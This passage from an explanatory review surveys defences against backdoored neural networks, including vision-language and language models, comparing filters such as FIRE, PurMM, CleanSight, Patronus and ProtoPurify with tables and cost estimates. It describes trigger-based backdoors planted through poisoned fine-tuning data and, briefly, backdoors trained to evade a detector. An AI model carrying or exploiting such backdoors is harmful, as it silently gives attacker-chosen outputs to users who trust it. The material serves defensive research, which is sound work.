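Training REFINE's filter took 36.7 minutes on one consumer GPU. Filtering and classifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images then took 6.31 seconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds per image. ZIP takes about 1.4 seconds per image, so REFINE is faster overall, including training, after roughly 1,570 images. But the filter works with only one network, so a new version of the classifier needs a new filter.

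REFINE also needs far more data than most repairs. In the main tests, it used images that resembled the classifier's training data. With the whole CIFAR-10 training set, clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.2% in one test, and with a fifth of the set it fell to 83.9%. In a separate test with a tenth of the set, clean accuracy was about 78% for each of four attacks. The attack success rate stayed below 3% throughout. The images can also come from another source. Clean accuracy was 88.4% with CINIC-10, a different collection of images in the same ten classes.

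For a black-box service that returns confidence scores, Chen and colleagues first train a substitute network to imitate it. They train the filter on the substitute and then put it in front of the original service. Attack success was below 4% for all seven attacks, and clean accuracy fell by 2.2 to 4.1 points.

The substitute alone often did better than the original network with REFINE. It learned from clean images, and for six of the seven attacks it hardly picked up the backdoor. The exception was the warp attack, which worked on the substitute 99.8% of the time. In the patch test, the substitute had 91.2% clean accuracy and a 1.2% attack success rate with no defence, while the original network with REFINE had 88.2% clean accuracy. A defender who has trained such a substitute could use it instead of the service.

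### FIRE: subtracting the trigger inside the network

FIRE (Feature-space Inference-time REpair), by Ahlers and colleagues, changes the activations while the network processes an image, leaving the pixels and the weights unchanged. It assumes that a trigger shifts the activations in some layer by roughly the same amount and in the same direction for every image. FIRE subtracts that shift, which is the trigger-activated change that pruning methods try to estimate.

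Let h be the list of activations that an image produces in one layer, and b̂ the estimated shift. FIRE replaces h with

h̃ = h − α·b̂, with α = 1,

and lets the remaining layers process the result. If the defender had the same images with and without the trigger, b̂ would be the average difference between their activations. In use, FIRE has only suspicious images and some unrelated clean ones, so it combines two estimates:

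b̂ = ½·(μ_trig − μ_clean) + ½·(μ_trig − μ_aug).

Here μ_trig is the average activation over the suspicious images seen so far, μ_clean is the average over clean images, and μ_aug is the average over blurred and recoloured copies of the suspicious images. The second half of the formula assumes that the trigger is more fragile than the rest of the picture, so blurring removes more of the trigger's effect.

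Consider a layer with three activations, and use only the first half of the estimate at full weight to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose the clean average is (2, 1, 0) and two triggered images give (3, 1, 4) and (1, 1, 4). Their average is (2, 1, 4), so

b̂ = (2, 1, 4) − (2, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 4).

The activations of a new triggered image change from (1, 3, 4) to (1, 3, 0). This removes the trigger's contribution and leaves the first two numbers, which represent the picture, unchanged.

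The same example shows why FIRE works poorly at first. After the first triggered image, the estimate is (3, 1, 4) − (2, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 4). Subtracting it from that image gives (2, 1, 0), the clean average, so everything specific to the picture is lost. The estimate from blurred copies reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Which layer to correct

Ahlers and colleagues first tested the idea under ideal conditions, with 100 pairs of images and a known trigger. They applied the correction at one of five points in an 18-layer network, from point 0, after the first convolutional layer, to point 4, after the last block. The table shows recovered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

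| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Point 0 | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.8% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| Blended | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| Warp | 91.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Input-aware | 91.3% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

A blended trigger adds the same pattern to every image, so the shift is consistent from the start. An input-aware trigger looks different on each image, and the network maps these patterns to a common direction only in its last block. Guan, Sun and colleagues similarly found that triggers with little in common at pixel level can activate the same deep neurons. Correcting too late is also harmful, probably because the deeper layers have already discarded details of the original picture.

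Subtracting one fixed list of numbers at the best layer brought recovered accuracy to within one point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 combinations of attack, network and dataset. The largest gap was 13.4 points, for input-aware triggers on traffic signs. These results support the view that many networks store a backdoor as a simple rule, since a fixed subtraction often cancels it.

### Speed and accuracy in use

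A real defender does not know the trigger or the best layer, so FIRE tries the layers in order and returns the first label that differs from the network's original one. The new label can still be wrong, which is one reason the results are much lower than in the ideal test. The table compares FIRE's recovered accuracy at the first and tenth triggered images with that of the simple filter that shrinks and pads each image.

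| Images and trigger | Clean accuracy | Shrink and pad | FIRE, 1st image | FIRE, 10th image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 91.9% | 67.4% | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 93.6% | 33.8% | 25.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 91.2% | 65.6% | 17.6% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 91.3% | 62.4% | 24.6% | 72.1% |
| Traffic signs, patch | 96.1% | 27.1% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
| Traffic signs, blended | 97.1% | 4.1% | 34.6% | 61.9% |
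| Traffic signs, warp | 96.8% | 41.7% | 20.3% | 42.3% |
| Traffic signs, input-aware | 97.5% | 58.5% | 71.2% | 61.9% |

By the tenth image, FIRE did better than ZIP in all 21 combinations, but it often remained 20 or more points below clean accuracy. More examples do not always help, since in three of the traffic-sign tests, including the input-aware one, recovered accuracy was lower at the tenth image than at the first.

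On the first image, shrinking and padding beat FIRE in 17 of the 21 combinations. Ahlers and colleagues also combined the two methods, using shrunken copies in place of blurred ones and dropping the clean average. This version did as well as shrinking alone on the first image, and its accuracy improved with further images for six of seven attacks. It looks like a sensible default for a defender who must get the first few images right.

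FIRE takes 0.21 to 0.24 seconds to compute the clean averages and then 11 to 27 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU. It takes about a hundredth of ZIP's time per image but is several times slower than shrinking and padding, which takes 3 to 5 milliseconds. The defender must read and change activations during a pass through the network, so FIRE cannot run on a black-box service. The tests used 100 clean images, but about ten were enough for most attacks.

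### Dependence on a detector

FIRE treats every image it receives as triggered, so another system must decide which images to send it. The running times do not include that system's time, and any triggered image it misses goes straight to the backdoored network. Across seven CIFAR-10 attacks, FIRE recovered an average of 73% of triggered images at the tenth image. If a detector caught 90% of triggered images and FIRE recovered 73% of those, the two together would recover about 66%. An attacker can make detection harder by weakening the trigger, as Lin and colleagues did against Scale-Up, one of the detectors that Ahlers and colleagues suggest.

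FIRE's estimate of the trigger's direction can tolerate some false alarms. When 10% of the flagged images were clean, average recovered accuracy at the tenth image fell by 1.2 points, and with 20% it fell by 4.3 points. False alarms may do more harm to the wrongly flagged images themselves. FIRE looks for a label that differs from the original one, so if the network had classified a clean image correctly, any change to its label is a mistake.

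## Language and vision-language models

FIRE and the other defences described so far protect networks that choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. BDMAE, TRIM and CETF look for triggers by checking whether the label changes. This test is much weaker for text because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

Text also complicates measurement. Attack success is usually the share of triggered images for which the attacker's sentence appears in the answer, so a model that produced gibberish would score zero. Researchers measure task accuracy by comparing the model's answers with human answers. For captions, they often use CIDEr, which scores overlap with human captions and can exceed 100.

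In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the image into several hundred vectors, called image tokens. A small adapter converts them into a form that the language model can process along with the words of the question. In each layer of the language model, every token takes information from earlier tokens, in proportions set by attention weights that add up to 1. Each layer has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data that a customer uses to fine-tune the adapter or a small set of added weights known as LoRA.

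### PurMM: finding the tokens that attract attention

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *PurMM*, found that a trigger draws attention away from the rest of the picture, mostly in the deeper layers. Their filter removes the image tokens that attract unusual attention:

1. The model processes the image and question as usual. PurMM averages the attention weights over all heads in each layer.
2. For each image token j, it computes the average attention from later positions, v_j = (1/(T − j + 1)) · Σᵢ A(i, j), where i runs from j to the last token T and A(i, j) is the attention that token i gives to token j.
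3. A clustering algorithm groups the tokens by v_j in each layer. PurMM suspects every token in the group with the highest average.
4. It keeps a suspect only if the deeper half of the layers also flagged that token or one of its eight neighbours in the image.
5. It sets the remaining suspects to zero and runs the model again to produce the answer.

Step 4 protects ordinary image content that attracts attention only in the early layers. Without it, the score for captions of triggered images fell from 65.4 to 47.5.

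Jiang and colleagues tested a black square in the centre of the image, with sides a sixteenth as long as the image's. They used the models LLaVA (7 billion parameters) and InternVL (8 billion). Of the three tasks, the first two are question answering and the third is captioning, scored with CIDEr.

| Model and task | Clean score before | Clean score after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
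|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 87.3 | 84.6 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 82.3 | 80.1 | 84.4% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k captions | 71.2 | 66.2 | 83.0% | 5.4% |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.9 | 90.3 | 97.5% | 8.5% |
| InternVL, IconQA | 97.2 | 93.9 | 93.1% | 31.5% |
| InternVL, Flickr30k captions | 47.8 | 46.2 | 85.5% | 27.3% |

Unlike most of the repair studies, this one also measures recovered accuracy. After purification, LLaVA correctly answered 83.9% of triggered questions on ScienceQA, almost the same as for clean questions, and 72.6% on IconQA.

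PurMM did much worse on InternVL, possibly because it assumes the image tokens form a single square grid, whereas InternVL can divide an image into several tiles. PurMM also doesn't test whether a trigger is present. Clustering always produces a group with the highest average, so the filter removes tokens from clean images too, which explains the loss of clean accuracy.

PurMM runs the model twice, which roughly doubles the computation for each image, but Jiang and colleagues report that it is still more efficient than diffusion filters. They designed it only for local triggers. It still worked when an image contained two or three copies of the trigger, with attack success of 2.9% and 3.6%.

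### CleanSight: checking for a trigger first

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, also use attention (they are not the group behind the orthogonality study). Their filter, CleanSight, changes an input only if the balance of attention between image and question looks abnormal. For each head in three middle layers, it computes

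S = (attention on image tokens) / (attention on question tokens),

using the attention of the last token before the model produces the next word. LLaVA has 32 heads per layer, which gives 96 ratios. CleanSight compares them with their averages μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ over 200 clean examples:

d = √(Σᵢ ((Sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²).

On a typical clean input, each squared term averages about 1, so d is about 10. Suppose one head normally gives 0.2 of its attention to the image and 0.4 to the question. The ratio is then 0.5, and suppose its standard deviation is 0.1. If a trigger changes the two shares to 0.5 and 0.2, the ratio becomes 2.5, which is 20 standard deviations above normal. That head alone raises d to about 22. CleanSight flags an input if its d is higher than that of 99% of the clean examples.

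For a flagged input, CleanSight finds every image token that receives more than 0.0001 of any head's attention in the last of the three layers. It then blocks attention to those tokens in all later layers and for the rest of the answer, without making the model start again.

This threshold is so low that a head spreading just 6% of its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 image tokens would put every token above it. CleanSight may therefore discard much of the image along with the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues applied the pruning to every input, accuracy on clean questions fell by 9 to 14 points. They suggest the loss was limited because the early layers had already passed on much of the image's content.

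Removing 90% of the image tokens at random left attack success between 98.8% and 100%. If a trigger patch covers nine tokens, this removes all nine about 39% of the time, so the attack should weaken if it depends on those tokens alone. The trigger's influence has probably spread to other tokens before the removal, so a filter that removed only the tokens under the patch might fail.

CleanSight brought attack success below 5% in all 24 combinations of six attacks and four datasets, including those with blended and warped triggers. Most reported rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests about 256 test images per combination. A result of 0% is therefore compatible with a true rate of around 1%. Scores on clean inputs usually stayed within a few points of the undefended model's. The largest drop was in CIDEr on Flickr8k captions, from 104.2 to 85.9, with VLOOD, an attack designed for vision-language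 models.

Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade the filter by keeping the ratios near normal or spreading attention evenly over the image. Attack success after CleanSight was at most 7.4%. They report no running times, but the method needs no second pass or extra network. Its main overhead is probably reading the attention weights in three layers, since fast implementations of attention avoid storing them.

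Like FIRE, both methods change what happens inside the network, so they need white-box access.

### Pixel-based filters in the same tests

Zhang and colleagues compared CleanSight with filters that change the image itself. The table shows attack success on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, with accuracy on clean questions in brackets.

| Defence | Patch | Blended | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
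| None | 100% (62.9) | 100% (67.1) | 100% (68.1) |
| Blur | 100% (59.0) | 100% (41.0) | 99.2% (27.5) |
| Flip, shrink and rotate | 82.8% (56.5) | 97.7% (55.1) | 92.6% (12.2) |
| BDMAE, adapted | 88.3% (29.3) | 100% (26.8) | 99.2% (5.7) |
| SampDetox | 94.5% (61.6) | 98.8% (65.0) | 95.3% (63.0) |
| ZIP | 80.5% (59.4) | 84.8% (64.1) | 7.0% (66.2) |
| CleanSight | 0% (62.6) | 0% (68.4) | 0% (68.1) |

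Pixel filters did somewhat better on captions. On the COCO dataset, the patch attack still succeeded 34.3% of the time with ZIP and 27.0% with BDMAE. The comparison is unfair to BDMAE because the adapted version uses only its image-similarity score, not its label-change score, which often worked better on photographs.

The warp results probably reflect this particular attack more than blurring in general. Zhang and colleagues left out the training step that Nguyen and Tran used against pixel-level artefacts. If the model learned to respond to the slight smoothing that a warp causes, blurring a clean image could activate the backdoor. That would explain why blur cut clean accuracy so sharply, and why ZIP, which restores detail after blurring, worked well.

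Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with their black-square trigger. On ScienceQA with LLaVA, the attack success rate was still 74.9% after ZIP, and the model answered only 23.2% of triggered questions correctly. It answered 17.8% correctly with DiffPure and 6.8% with SampDetox. On captioning with InternVL, however, DiffPure had a lower attack success rate than PurMM (22.4% compared with 27.3%), although captions of clean images were much worse with DiffPure.

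Zhang and colleagues conclude that these backdoors depend on attention and are largely insensitive to pixel changes. The patch results support this only in part, since a filter that fully removed the patch would also stop the attack. Their 30-pixel patch may have been too large for ZIP, which also did worse against larger patches in image classifiers.

### Adding clean examples to a text prompt

*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for text that needs no access to the model's internals. The defender puts correctly labelled examples of the task before each query. The trigger stays in the query, but the examples make the model more likely to label the text by its content.

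The main tests used five examples per class. The defender can choose them at random, pick those most similar to the query, or add explanations of the labels, which Mo and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. The table shows attack success on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. SST-2 contains film reviews in two classes, and TREC contains questions in six classes. Back-translation translates the query into Chinese and back to disrupt the trigger.

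| Trigger | SST-2: none | Random examples | With explanations | Back-translation | TREC: none | Random examples | With explanations | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1% | 17.3% | 10.3% | 29.0% | 99.2% | 39.5% | 12.0% | 48.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.0% | 60.0% | 52.9% | 50.0% | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 76.2% |
| Biblical style | 69.1% | 38.5% | 27.6% | 31.4% | 52.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
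| Sentence structure | 100% | 55.0% | 40.5% | 33.8% | 100% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 7.7% |

The defence nearly eliminated three of the four attacks on TREC but was much less reliable on SST-2, where back-translation worked better against two triggers. Clean accuracy fell from about 97% to around 89–91% on TREC but hardly changed on SST-2. Because SST-2 has only two classes, a triggered review that isn't given the target label should be given the true one. An attack success rate of 52.9% therefore means that the model classified about 47% of triggered reviews correctly.

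The examples must suit the task, which the defender may not know in advance, so Mo and colleagues also tried selecting examples from a mixed pool of 28 tasks. This sometimes worked as well as using examples from the right task. They also asked a backdoored Llama 3 model to check its own first answer. On SST-2, this cut attack success from 99.7% to 23.4% for rare-word triggers and from 100% to 30.7% for the fixed-sentence trigger, while clean accuracy stayed around 96%.

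### The cost in tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. With C classes, k examples per class and L tokens per example, the defence adds

C · k · L

tokens to every query. The table assumes 30 tokens for an example and its label, another 50 for an explanation, and 60 for the original query with its instructions.

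| Task | Examples | Extra tokens | Total input | Extra with explanations | Total input with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 2 classes | 10 | 300 | 6 times as long | 800 | 14 times |
| Tweet Emotion, 4 classes | 20 | 600 | 11 times | 1,600 | 28 times |
| TREC, 6 classes | 30 | 900 | 16 times | 2,400 | 41 times |

A million TREC queries would need 900 million extra input tokens, or 2.4 billion with explanations. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, that is $900 or $2,400. Explanations may also lengthen the output, because the model tends to copy the format and explain its own answer. With five examples for each of 100 classes, every query would need 15,000 extra tokens even without explanations.

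Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their defence takes more time and computation. A defender could reduce both by using the same examples for every query, because many services can store the processed form of a repeated prompt opening and reuse it. This would not work for examples chosen to match each query.

### Patronus: removing backdoors before fine-tuning

Some attackers publish a backdoored language model for others to fine-tune. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which each trigger word forces the model's internal summary of a text to a fixed vector, whatever the text is about. These backdoors survive fine-tuning and can affect many tasks.

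Patronus first searches for the triggers. It starts with random words and repeatedly replaces them, using gradients to estimate which substitutes would make the texts they are inserted into least like the originals and most like each other. A word counts as a trigger if inserting it lowers the cosine similarity between a text and its original to below 0.4 and raises the similarity between different triggered texts to above 0.9. In one backdoored model, these values were 0.08 and 0.99.

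The repair then trains the model to give a text the same internal summary with and without the trigger. A second term in the loss keeps the summaries of clean texts close to those produced by a frozen copy of the model.

The repair of BERT-base (110 million parameters) converged in three epochs of 5 minutes and 32 seconds each, or about 17 minutes in total, and used 15 GB of memory on H800 data-centre GPUs. That time excludes the search for triggers. In the most thorough setting, the search took about 31 hours for 30 models with one type of attack, or roughly an hour each, although some of these models were larger than BERT-base. A faster search took about nine minutes per model but found fewer triggers.

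The repair targeted three backdoor attacks of this kind, NeuBA and two versions of POR, with six triggers in each model. For one version of POR, attack success after fine-tuning on SST-2 was 99.6% without the repair and 9.0% with it, compared with 8.0% for a model that never had a backdoor. On OLID, a set of offensive posts, the repair reduced attack success from 100% to 45.6%, still well above the clean model's 30.9%. Zhao and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of clean models, which is true for most of the tasks but not for OLID.

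Another version adds the discovered triggers, with correct labels, to the user's fine-tuning data. It reduced attack success on OLID to 31.1%. Neither version covers every text trigger, because the search looks for words and would miss a Biblical style or an unusual sentence structure.

### Plato's Form: purification as a service

*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a service to which owners submit suspicious models. Its method, ProtoPurify, relies on the observation that different backdoors change a model's weights in similar ways.

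Before it receives any models, the service simulates attacks on the same base model. For each attack, it trains one copy on poisoned data and one on clean data, then subtracts the weights:

v = θ_backdoored − θ_clean.

The subtraction removes most of what both copies learned about the ordinary task. Averaging these differences over several attacks gives a prototype of a backdoor. The service makes one prototype for each dataset and selects the one most similar to the submitted model's total change from the base model.

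ProtoPurify leaves the lower layers alone, where the change barely resembles the prototype. In each higher layer, it splits the change ΔW into independent components,

ΔW = Σᵢ λᵢ · aᵢbᵢᵀ,

where λᵢ is the size of component i. It measures how closely each component matches the prototype and multiplies λᵢ by 1 − α for those that match unusually well. With α = 0.9, a component of size 5 shrinks to 0.5. Adding the components back to the base weights gives the repaired model.

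Repairing a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters took 5 to 10 minutes. On Llama 3 with an ordinary trigger word, repair reduced attack success on SST-2 from 100% to 9.3% and clean accuracy from 95.4% to 92.5%. The prototypes came from classification tasks but also worked on chat models, where attack success was at most 9% for three attacks on each of two models.

Chen and colleagues' classification results are weaker than their summary, which reports attack success below 10% with less than a 3% loss of accuracy. Attack success stayed above 10% in 24 of 40 combinations and averaged 12.2% overall. The worst case was 33.1%, for a backdoor in Mistral that responds to a topic instead of a fixed phrase. With the same type of attack on Llama 3, clean accuracy fell by 8.8 points on one dataset. On models without a backdoor, the repair reduced accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 points.

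For each base model, the service needs the weights and a new set of prototypes. Ten simulated attacks require 20 training runs, so the preparation takes about 67 hours if each run takes 200 minutes. If each conventional repair also takes 200 minutes, the service saves computation after about 21 submitted models.

### Whether repair is impractical for large models

Jiang and colleagues call retraining infeasible for large multimodal models and say that it disrupts services already in use. Zhang and colleagues say that retraining also requires clean data and often harms performance on the customer's task. Mo and colleagues describe fine-tuning language models as prohibitively costly.

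The measurements do not support the claim that repair takes too much computation for models of the size tested. In the CleanSight experiments, the attacker planted each backdoor by fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, so retraining the same adapter on 3,000 clean examples should take about as long. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that anyone with the computing resources to fine-tune a model can also run their fine-tuning defence. ProtoPurify needs no training for each submitted model. Repair also need not interrupt a service for long, because the provider can repair a copy and then switch to it.

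Larger models take more computation to defend. If the Patronus repair time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, repairing a 7-billion-parameter model would take nearly 18 hours on the same hardware, plus the time for the search. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so adding 900 tokens of examples to a query for that model takes about 12.6 trillion operations, or 0.063 seconds on a GPU that performs 200 trillion per second. By the same break-even calculation as for image classifiers, an 18-hour repair would take as long as adding examples to about a million queries. A 10-minute repair with ProtoPurify would take as long as adding them to about 9,500.

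CleanSight adds so little computation per image that repairing the model instead might never save much, so the choice between CleanSight and repair depends more on accuracy and reliability. Anyone who can run CleanSight or PurMM can read the model's internals and usually has the weights, so repair is also an option.

The objection about accuracy has better support. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning of a backdoored Llama 3 cut clean accuracy on a set of emotional messages from 93.8% to 43.3%, and the attack still succeeded 13.2% of the time. ProtoPurify kept clean accuracy at 90.2% and reduced attack success to 6.3%. The need for clean data is also an obstacle, because a customer whose dataset contains poisoned examples may not know which ones to remove. Of the defences in these five papers, only the prompt-based ones work for customers of a black-box service.

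### Which results may not carry over

The Patronus results are the hardest to apply to current language models. The main tests cover models with 11 to 400 million parameters, and the repair time was measured only on BERT-base. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo, and the repair reduced one attack's success rate on a set of tweets from 95.3% to 8.7%. But GPT-Neo is still small, with 1.3 billion parameters, and the task was still classification. The search relies on all triggered texts producing nearly the same internal vector, which may not hold for a backdoor that makes a chat model write different harmful answers to different questions.

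Defensive demonstrations have a similar limit. The main tests used a model with 7 billion parameters and short texts with at most six possible labels. A larger model may follow the examples better, but examples are harder to choose for open-ended requests, and longer examples use more tokens.

CleanSight has the best evidence that a defence works across model sizes. On four versions of Qwen3-VL, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, it reduced the success rate of three attacks from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points. All of these backdoors were planted by fine-tuning, usually with half of the examples poisoned, and made the model produce one fixed sentence. On LLaVA, CleanSight still worked when only 1% of the examples were poisoned. None of the five papers tests a model with more than 32 billion parameters or a vision-language backdoor planted during pretraining. Such a backdoor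 might not draw the model's attention to the trigger in the same way.
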